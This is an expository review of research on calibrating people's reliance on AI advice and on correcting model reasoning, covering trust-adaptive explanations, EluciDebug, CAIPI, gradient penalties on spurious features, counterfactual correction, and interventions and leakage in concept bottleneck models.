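Telling people to be careful takes less effort than explaining every answer, but it may not work. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to classify images, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice became much less accurate partway through. Some participants had been told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and the others had received neutral instructions. The sceptical instructions made performance worse. The advice came without explanations, so participants had little basis for deciding which advice to doubt, and general suspicion can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

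More specific warnings had a modest effect in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK rated their trust in an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment, made by a fine-tuned EfficientNet-V2-S image classifier, came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced the model. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the model's prediction. This group's trust ratings for individual cases differed from those of the group given the least information, but its overall trust in the system did not clearly differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

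The researchers also measured how far each person's trust was from the AI's actual performance. The set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, while the introductory information accounted for only another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than instructions. But some of the difference comes from how the gap is measured. The AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so people who gave identical ratings after seeing different sets would still have had different gaps. The two figures were much closer for the trust ratings themselves, at about 6% and 5%.

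Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never learned the true diagnoses, whereas people in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment learned the correct answer after every trial and improved quickly.

Designers can also force people to think before they accept advice. Ventura and colleagues describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that people tend to like a system less when it forces them to engage.

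Later results are mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes a one-step workflow, in which people see the AI's suggestion immediately, from a two-step workflow, in which they decide first. It cites a large study by Green and Chen in which the two-step workflow improved joint performance. But *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), which compared the two workflows with and without explanations, found that deciding first did not reduce over-reliance.

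This may be because committing to an answer makes people think about the question, but not necessarily about the advice that follows. Participants in the car-price experiment also answered before seeing the advice, and they still changed right answers to wrong ones.

### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

An explanation that argues for the AI's answer pushes all readers toward accepting it, whether they already trust the AI too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the explanation according to how much each person trusted the AI at that moment.

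Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems in the same way:

1. The participant answers alone.
2. The AI gives its answer and a confidence figure.
3. The participant makes a final decision.
4. The participant learns the right answer and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

In most of the experiments, the AI was a script that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Trust strongly predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' first answer differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

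The adaptive version gave an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected, counting only problems on which people initially disagreed with the AI. Supporting arguments reduced this total by 9–38% across three settings when trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced it by 19–36% when trust was high.

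Showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting arguments made the doctors' decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

They also tested delays without explanations. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't help. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for some of the argument's benefit.

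The final experiment replaced the script with a real language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and had 30 people in each group. The model answered each science question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. Its reasoning for that answer was the supporting argument, and its reasoning for the other option, if it had produced any, was the counter-argument.

| Trust before the problem | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
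| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low or high | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These are some of the largest improvements from explanations in recent experiments, but they depend on information that real systems rarely have. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and reported their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, and no method could reliably identify moments of high or low trust.

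The rule also treats very high trust as a mistake. This was reasonable here, because the calibrated AI was right 71% of the time, while unaided laypeople scored 67% and doctors 74%. If an AI were right 95% of the time and its users 70%, users would usually be right to trust it highly, and a counter-argument could lead them to reject good advice.

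## Correcting the features a model uses

An insurance clerk who can only accept or reject a program's answers has to catch the same mistake every time. If she could tell the program that it relies on the wrong feature, it might stop making that mistake.

Even an accurate model can use a feature wrongly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a model for deciding which pneumonia patients need care first. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given these patients better care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, so correcting labels would not have helped, and someone had to correct how the model used asthma.

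The overview by Teso and colleagues includes three ways of passing such a correction to a model. Software can change the model's numbers directly, add training examples, or add a term to the formula that training minimises.

### Editing word weights in EluciDebug

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, changed the numbers directly. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders. It follows three principles for explanations and four for corrections:

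| Principle | What it asks of the designer | What EluciDebug does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be sound | Don't describe the model as simpler than it is | Sizes each word on the screen by the model's own probabilities |
| Be complete | Don't leave out anything the model uses | Shows every word in the model, the size of each folder and the confidence of each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short enough to follow | Starts with only ten words |
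| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Lets users drag a word's bar up or down, and add or remove words |
| Be reversible | Let people undo a harmful change | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Honour feedback | Never ignore a correction | Keeps a correction at full strength as the model learns from more messages |
| Show small changes | Make the effect of each correction visible | Marks changes in confidence with arrows, and messages that have switched folder with a grey background |

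Sound and complete explanations tend to be long, and long explanations overwhelm people. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this problem by simplifying the model instead of the explanation. EluciDebug starts with the ten words that best separate the two folders, whereas the 2009 email sorter used thousands. In the researchers' tests, a model with 50 automatically chosen words scored no better than one with ten.

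The principle of honouring feedback draws on Yang and Newman's study of learning thermostats. People became less willing to give feedback when it seemed to have no effect on the thermostat.

Each bar in EluciDebug shows the probability of a word in one folder:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) ÷ (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and ΣF is the total for all words. The smoothing term p is an imaginary extra count, normally 1 for every word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in a folder would have a probability of zero for that folder, and one such word in a message would rule the folder out.

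To file a message, the model computes a score for each folder:

score(folder) = P(folder) × P(word₁ | folder)^f₁ × P(word₂ | folder)^f₂ × …

P(folder) is the folder's share of the training messages, and f₁ is how many times the first word occurs in the new message. A word that doesn't occur has no effect, because its probability is raised to the power of zero. This removes the problem with "please" in the 2009 sorter, where absent words also affected the result.

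When a user drags a bar upward, EluciDebug increases p for that word in that folder. Suppose the vocabulary has 50 words and the hockey folder contains 100 words of text, including "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) twice. With every p at 1, the probability of "stanley" in the hockey folder is (1 + 2) ÷ (50 + 100), or 3/150. The baseball folder has the same length but doesn't contain the word, so its probability there is 1/150. One occurrence of "stanley" therefore favours hockey by a factor of 3.

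If the user raises the hockey bar until p is 10, Σp goes from 50 to 59, the probability becomes 12/159, and the factor rises to about 11. For a message that contains the word twice, the model squares the factor, so the result rises from 9 to about 128. The change also lowers the hockey probability of every other word by about 6%, because the total has grown from 150 to 159.

A fixed p would lose influence as the folder filled up. In the example, the ten imaginary occurrences outnumber the two real ones by five to one. If the real count grows to 20, EluciDebug raises the imaginary count to 100 to keep that ratio.

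### What people achieved by correcting words

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, all from online newsgroups. Participants had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only file messages by hand.

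The researchers scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages the model puts in a folder that belong there. Recall is the share of messages belonging in the folder that the model puts there.

| Average per person | Full EluciDebug | Filing only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages filed by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 | – |
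| F1 of the model they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| F1 when rebuilt with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the model (0–24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

When the model started with ten words, people who could add or remove words got better results with fewer actions than people who couldn't. Their final models used about 36 words, while the others still used ten. Given the earlier test with 50 words, the larger number of words probably doesn't explain the better results. People who could change the words also removed an average of 7.4 of the ten that the software had initially chosen.

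After the sessions, the researchers rebuilt each person's model using every word from the messages that person had filed. This time the filing-only group, which had filed almost four times as many messages, scored higher (0.94 against 0.87). The rebuilt models included none of the word corrections, so the comparison doesn't show that the corrections did harm.

However, people with the full program scored 0.85 with a short word list and their corrections, compared with 0.87 with all the words and no corrections. The corrections may mainly have made up for the short list, which was meant to keep the explanations readable.

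Correcting words still makes sense when examples are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a colleague's messages about hockey in her sports folder, but the season may be over before she has enough of them to train a model. When they compared participants after the same number of actions, the filing-only group never did better, even with all the words included. But the word controls seem to have drawn people away from filing. Three people with the full program filed no messages, while everyone in the filing-only group filed at least 56.

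The 52% higher score for understanding comes with caveats. Participants saw three short training messages and had to explain how a model trained on them would classify twelve new ones. The full-program group also received a chart of the model's important words and could read some answers from it. Most of their advantage came from words with no obvious link to the topic (6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8 for the other group). Few people in either group understood that folder size mattered. Across all participants, the correlation between understanding and the F1 of the person's model was only 0.28.

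### Turning a correction into new examples

A neural network has no single number for the word "stanley" that a user could adjust. Teso and Kersting (2019) introduced CAIPI in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a method that instead turns the user's correction into training examples, which any learned model can use. They call the general approach explanatory interactive learning, in which the model explains its predictions during training and a person corrects both the predictions and the explanations.

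CAIPI repeats the following steps:

1. The software picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME estimates which parts of the example mattered most to the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.
4. For each marked part, the software makes several copies of the example. It changes that part in each copy and keeps the label.
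5. The model trains again with the copies included.

Suppose a model files a message under hockey because Bob sent it. The user marks "Bob", and the software adds copies of the message with Alice, Carol and David as the senders, all labelled hockey. The sender is now a weaker predictor of the folder, so the model has to use other features.

Suppose a model with two features gives an example the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₂ is the irrelevant feature. Two copies of an example have the same x₁ but different values of x₂, say 0 and 1. If the trained model gives both copies the same score, then w₂ × 0 = w₂ × 1, so w₂ must be 0. In practice, training on the copies only pushes w₂ towards zero, and there is no such guarantee for a neural network.

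Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a grey patch to a corner of every picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The shade was therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the class in the training data but had nothing to do with the clothing itself.

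A small neural network trained on these pictures got 48% of the test pictures right. Training with one altered copy of each picture raised this to 82%, and training with five copies raised it to 86%. Accuracy on the training pictures fell from 98% to 92%, as one would expect once the patch no longer indicated the answer.

The software had the location of every patch and altered them all, without anyone marking them by hand. The result therefore shows what perfect corrections to a whole data set can do, but not how much a person could correct in an afternoon.

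Whether corrections work also depends on the model. In another simulation, two rules fitted the labels of small coloured images equally well. One was that all four corners had the same colour, and the other was that three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Corrections steered a model whose training favoured using few features towards whichever rule the researchers chose. They had little effect on a similar model trained without that preference, which kept mixing the two rules.

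In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Teso and Kersting note that a model's explanations can be very bad early in training. Bad explanations give people plenty to correct, but can also draw their attention to irrelevant parts of the example. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest leaving explanations off for the first few rounds.

### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong features

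Ross and colleagues changed the training itself. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a number called the loss, which usually measures how wrong its answers are. They added a penalty for relying on features that someone has marked as irrelevant:

loss = Σ −y log(ŷ) + λ₁ Σ (A × s)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

- The first term is about right answers. For each example, y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability that the model gives to each. The term is small when the correct answer gets a high probability.
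- The second term is about right reasons. A is 1 if someone has marked a feature as irrelevant in that example, and 0 otherwise. The slope s is ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x, where the sum runs over all possible answers. It measures how sharply the model's output changes when the feature x changes slightly. The sum in the penalty runs over all examples and features, but unmarked features add nothing because their A is 0.
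- The third term is common in ordinary training and keeps the weights θ small.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms. Ross and colleagues used a λ₁ of 1,000 in most experiments. At that setting, a slope of 0.01 at one marked pixel adds 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 to the loss. The first term adds about the same amount when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, since −log(0.9) is about 0.105.

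Engineers often choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values on examples held back from training. This can lead to a poor choice if those examples contain the same spurious feature, because a model that ignores the feature will score lower on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size. In their test, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but with a far higher value the model ignored the labels and did no better than guessing.

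They penalised irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because a relevant feature can have a small slope for good reason. If a picture is obviously a 7, slightly changing one of its pixels should hardly affect the answer. A penalty also leaves the marked features in the data, so an imprecise mark does less damage than it would if those features were deleted.

The main experiment used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training digits right but only 55% of the test digits. With the penalty and the patches marked in every training image, it matched the 96% that the same network got on ordinary digits. On the clothing pictures, Teso and Kersting found that the penalty raised accuracy from 48% to 85%, about as much as CAIPI's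 copies did.

In these tests, too, the researchers added the spurious feature and supplied the marks themselves. In the coloured-image task, which Teso and Kersting later borrowed, switching the network from one rule to the other required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, marking 50 images was enough.

If nobody knows what to mark, the software can train a series of models, penalising each new one for using the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then picks the model that uses the most sensible features. On the digits with patches, the second model in the series was already as accurate as one trained on ordinary digits. Choosing between a few finished models may be easier for an expert than marking hundreds of examples.

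The penalty has two main limits. Marking features is difficult when they mean nothing to a person individually, as with pixels. The slope also describes only very small changes, so a network could have a slope near zero at a marked feature and still give a different answer when that feature changes a lot. CAIPI's copies include larger changes, but they add to the amount of training data.

### Diseased leaves on the wrong background

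The best-known application of the penalty comes from plant science. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them daily for five days, producing 2,410 images. A hyperspectral camera recorded many wavelengths of light, including some that people can't see.

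The network for these images reached an accuracy of 99% (averaged over the two classes), which was suspiciously high because only about half the infected samples had visible spots. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network showed that, for infected samples, it relied on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real, but it would be useless in a field.

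A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. Software marked everything outside the leaf in every image, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on those areas. They applied the penalty to the gradients in a late layer, where features correspond to larger regions of the image, instead of to single pixels.

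| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy on the unchanged images because the agar in them was still a useful clue. With the background replaced, the corrected network was more accurate than the original, which did no better than chance in one version of the test. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, perhaps because it still used the agar a little or because the artificial backgrounds interfered with its predictions. A test on leaves photographed in a field would have been more convincing, but the researchers had no such images.

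After the correction, the heat maps concentrated on the leaf and often on the disease spots. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the penalty's strength by looking at the heat maps.

They had less success with ordinary colour images. They tried correction strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but couldn't get the network to ignore the background completely. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%. Much of the useful information about the leaf was in wavelengths that colour images don't record, so this network had less information to use in place of the background. A correction can only redirect a model to better features if the data contains them.

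One expert judgement was enough to correct thousands of images here, because the same rule applied to all of them. The physiologist didn't review the images individually, and Schramowski and colleagues describe the interaction as simulated.

They also surveyed 106 people about trust, but these participants made no corrections. They watched a simulated AI learn a simple rule as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Participants' trust that the AI had learned the right rule rose when they saw no explanations or saw explanations that matched the rule. It did not rise significantly when the explanations pointed to a wrong rule, even though the predictions became perfect.

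### Marking the right features instead

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue against penalising wrong reasons, because a model that stops using one irrelevant feature may move to another, and nobody can list them all. They add that if people already know about a spurious feature, it is simpler to remove it from the data. In the plant study, for example, the researchers could have cut the leaves out of their backgrounds. Schramowski and colleagues point out that people don't need to know the right reasons in advance to correct a model interactively. That is a good argument for showing explanations, but the researchers could still have cropped the images once the physiologist had seen the problem.

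Tao and Shokri ask people to mark the part of each image that justifies its label, such as a bird's beak. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The network learns from the labels in the ordinary way.
2. The software hides everything outside the marked part and records the network's internal features for what remains. It then adjusts one extra layer so that the features for the full image become more like these.

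They keep the steps separate because a combined loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that the two parts partly cancel out.

They compared this with ordinary training and with the penalty from Ross and colleagues, averaging over 30 networks each time. In one task, the networks learned to tell simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, and were then tested on the heads alone. In another, the networks learned to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, and were then tested on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. In each task, a network that had learned the intended rule should pass the test.

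| Task | Training images | Labels only | Penalty on wrong features | Right features marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foxes and cats | 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| Foxes and cats | 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Triangles | 50 | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Triangles | 100 | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

Marking the right features also made training more consistent. Ten networks trained on the same 50 drawings of foxes and cats agreed on 93% of the test images, compared with 56% after training on labels only. In one setting, with 1,000 images of which only a tenth were foxes, the advantage disappeared and all three methods scored 82% to 83%.

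The penalty rarely did better than labels alone, which seems to contradict Ross and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Ross and colleagues had thousands of images, with one strong spurious feature and marks that covered it exactly. Tao and Shokri had small data sets, and most of their tests had no deliberately added spurious feature. The penalty is probably better at removing a known fault than at teaching a subtle rule from a few dozen examples.

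Better marks also cost more. Tao and Shokri quote crowd-work prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it. If each marked image needs both, it costs four times as much as one with only a label. They found that marks reduced the number of images needed by a factor of three to ten, so marking saves money in some cases but not all. They used marks prepared in advance, and nobody looked at or responded to the networks' explanations.

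### Accepting or rejecting altered images

Some spurious features, such as size, have no location that a person could mark. In a set of 1,507 microscope images of rat ovaries, growing follicles (the structures that contain egg cells) are usually larger than those at the earliest stage. Biologists tell them apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but a model can get most answers right from size alone. A heat map would highlight the follicle whichever feature the model used, and marking the follicle as irrelevant would remove the cell layers along with the size.

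In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) deal with this by showing people altered images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching him.) Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation or CFKD, works as follows:

1. Software alters an image just enough to change the model's answer.
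2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the feature that should decide the answer has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains again, and the cycle repeats.

For example, a model may have learned to identify hair colour from photographs that include very few blond men. When the software alters a picture of a blond woman until the model labels it "not blond", the result may be a picture of a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training data as an example of blond hair. The teacher has to recognise blond hair, but doesn't need to suspect beforehand that the model confuses hair colour with sex.

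Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each of the two classes, with and without the spurious feature, then averaged the four results. A model that relies entirely on the spurious feature scores about 50%.

| What the model classifies | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | CFKD | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
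| Smiling or serious faces | A copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond or other hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Tissue with or without cancer | Hospital that made the slide | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Stage of a follicle | Its size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

Apart from CFKD, the best method on four of the five data sets (tied on one) was RR-ClArC, a newer variant of the penalty that acts on features inside the network. CFKD beat it on every data set except the cancer slides. CFKD also worked when the spurious feature matched the label in every training image. Methods that give extra weight to exceptions can't handle this case, because there are none.

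In all five tests, the teacher was a second model trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial link between the spurious feature and the label. Bender and colleagues note that the other methods also had an advantage, because they received perfect information about which images contained the spurious feature. But anyone who had such a good teacher model could use it in place of the flawed one, so the figures are best read as an estimate of what a very reliable and patient expert could achieve.

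A human acted as the teacher in only one test, which used the squares with a weaker link between the two brightnesses. The person's judgements clearly improved the model, though less than the second model's judgements did. When the teacher answered at random, the model's performance fell to chance, so the improvement came from the judgements and not just from the extra images.

The method also depends heavily on the software that alters the images. When Bender and colleagues tried three older programs in its place, none improved the model for cancer slides, and two made it slightly worse. If the alterations are unrealistic or always change the same thing, even a perfect teacher can do little to correct the model.

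### Corrections from real people

Of the systems described here, only EluciDebug had a sizeable group of ordinary users making the corrections. Studies of models that process text use feedback from real people more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 of these studies. Ten used feedback from real people, four simulated it, and one didn't report its source. Most of the studies involved sorting texts into categories, a task in which people without special training can easily spot irrelevant words.

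One of the ten, a 2016 study, is close to what CAIPI was designed for. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, trained a model on newsgroup posts that contained many accidental clues to their topic. They showed crowd workers explanations of ten predictions and asked them to pick out words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed those words from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process twice. The model did better on new text after each round, although the workers were not experts in machine learning and saw only a few explanations, so corrections don't have to be perfect or complete to help.

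Simulated corrections are usually complete and correct. Teso and Kersting assumed that their simulated user would find every irrelevant part and never mark a relevant one. They suggest giving less weight to the extra copies when the people making corrections may be wrong, but they didn't test this. Schramowski and colleagues also list the effect of wrong feedback as an open problem, since even scientific experts don't always know the right reasons for a prediction.

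Some faults are also harder for people to spot than others. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni discuss FIND, a system that shows people an overview of what a text model has learned and lets them correct the model. FIND worked better on an obvious fault, gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on a subtle one, in which a model trained on reviews of one type of product was applied to reviews of another.

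## Correcting intermediate concepts

Most people can't interpret a single pixel, but they can judge the named concepts in a concept bottleneck model. The model's concept predictor estimates these concepts, and its label predictor computes the answer from them alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) popularised the design and used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify birds, with concepts such as wing colour.

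The standard way to train such a model requires a label for every concept in every training example. Engineers can train the concept predictor and the label predictor separately, so that the label predictor learns from the true concept values, or jointly, so that it learns from the concept predictor's outputs. This choice affects how well corrections work later.

### Correcting one answer

Suppose a model judges insurance claims from two concepts. It estimates the probability *a* that the damage doesn't match the description, and the probability *b* that the claim includes a valid receipt. The label predictor combines them into a score and turns the score into a probability of fraud:

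score = 3a − 2b − 0.5

P(fraud) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For one claim, the model estimates *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6. The score is 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.1, the probability of fraud is about 0.25, and the claim passes. But the clerk sees from the photographs that the damage doesn't match, so she sets *a* to 1, which raises the score to 1.3 and the probability to about 0.79. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention. The clerk only had to answer a question about the photographs, and the model recalculated the probability of fraud from her answer.

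In this simple version, correcting concept *a* does not change the model's estimate of concept *b*. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that also updates its estimates of related concepts when a person corrects one, so the person can make fewer corrections.

Either way, the intervention changes one answer. The model itself stays the same and will probably make the same mistake on a similar claim. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, added a memory to deal with this:

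1. When someone corrects a case, the software stores the correction along with the network's internal description of the case, which is a list of numbers.
2. For each new case, it finds the stored case with the most similar description.
3. If the two are close enough, it applies the stored correction automatically. Otherwise, it leaves the new case alone.

The engineers set "close enough" to the largest distance at which reusing corrections doesn't lower accuracy on the training data. On altered photographs of birds, the memory raised accuracy from 65% to 69%, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 75%. On coloured digits with a spurious feature, the memory reached 75% and fine-tuning reached 88%. The memory did better than fine-tuning (94% against 92%) in a test where the training data contained very few nines. It also takes much less computation than fine-tuning. However, the stored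 corrections came from the true labels, so they were all correct.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, change the model permanently. They build a concept bottleneck model that imitates an ordinary image classifier on the classes it tends to confuse, remove the concepts that contribute most to its errors, and train the original classifier to match the edited model. Accuracy rose by at most 2.64%. This shows that a change to concepts can spread to a whole model, but software chose which concepts to remove, so it doesn't show whether people would choose the right ones.

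### Concepts that carry hidden information

A correct intervention can make a model's answer worse if there is leakage, meaning that a concept estimate contains information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether a picture shows a man and encodes the name of a basketball team in its estimate of the concept "young".

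This is possible because small differences in the numerical estimate can encode other information. The model might output 0.62 for "young" when it detects the team's name and 0.58 when it doesn't. Both round to "yes", so the concept looks accurate. If a person confirms that the man is young by setting the value to 1, the label predictor loses the information about the team.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing what the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the label:

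leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept; label) ÷ H(label) − I(true concept; label) ÷ H(label))

H is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. If the true value of "young" removes 10% of the uncertainty and the model's estimate removes 35%, the leakage is 0.25.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, describes a simpler test. The researchers replaced a model's concept estimates with the yes-or-no answers they implied, so that 0.62 became 1. This corrects nothing, so it should do little harm if the model relies only on what the concepts mean. In models whose concepts came from automated tools, accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers filled in the true values. In one of these models, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the researchers corrected every concept with an uncertain estimate.

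High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a long enough list of concepts can give accurate predictions even if the concept layer is random.

Most researchers therefore try to remove leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise concept estimates for retaining information about the input. In one jointly trained bird-classification model, the penalty raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%, still far below the 91.9% of a network without concepts.

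Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage was right 48% of the time, while a model with 500 additional, unnamed values was right 73% of the time. To keep the larger model responsive to corrections, he added a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. The model then improved when he corrected its concepts. Of the five values that mattered most for each bird, it shared an average of 4.3 with the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when he left the term out.

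This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless. But nobody can read or correct the 500 unnamed values. If one of them encoded a spurious feature, such as the background of the photograph, no intervention on the named concepts would remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate, but replies that all neural networks can learn such shortcuts.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that relied more on their named concepts, with less information bypassing them, gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones.

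### Missing concepts and unexpected weights

Skirzyński and colleagues tested incomplete concept lists on pictures of two invented types of robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in their body parts. They wrote the rule that separates the two types, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. An ordinary neural network identified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept bottleneck model with the right concepts scored 84.5% on its own and 92% after perfect corrections.

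They then gave the model a list of concepts that an annotator might plausibly write after seeing the training pictures. The list had a concept for each of the six foot shapes in those pictures, rather than one for whether the feet were pointy or flat. In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot shapes. The right value for all six concepts was "no" for these robots, so the model could not represent whether their feet were pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

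Three newer designs that let extra information through did no better than the ordinary network on this list, even with perfect corrections. One had encoded the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a model trained on familiar feet couldn't decode. Leakage therefore doesn't reliably make up for a missing concept.

Even if the list of concepts is complete, the label predictor may weigh them differently from the person correcting them. If a clerk who considers a missing receipt almost proof of fraud set *b* to 0 in the earlier claim, the probability would rise only from 0.25 to 0.52.

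Changing the weights to match people's expectations can make corrections less effective. In the robot task, having knees counted against one of the types, but the concept predictor detected knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible rule that knees must not count negatively. This set the weight for knees to zero, so a person who corrected that concept would have seen no effect. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model stopped relying on a guess, but correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the rule.

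### Choosing which concept to ask about

People rarely have time to check every concept, so some systems suggest where to start. A good choice depends on both the concept's weight and the model's uncertainty about it. In the insurance example, the probability of fraud could range from 0.15 to 0.79 depending on the true value of *a*, and from 0.13 to 0.52 depending on *b*. But the model is already fairly certain that *a* is 0, and much less certain about *b*. If its estimates are calibrated, checking either concept would change the probability of fraud by about 0.18 on average.

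Concepts can also matter in combination. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a set of small decision trees to imitate the label predictor. For each case, the system uses the trees to find combinations of up to three concepts whose contribution varies most between the possible answers, and queries those concepts first.

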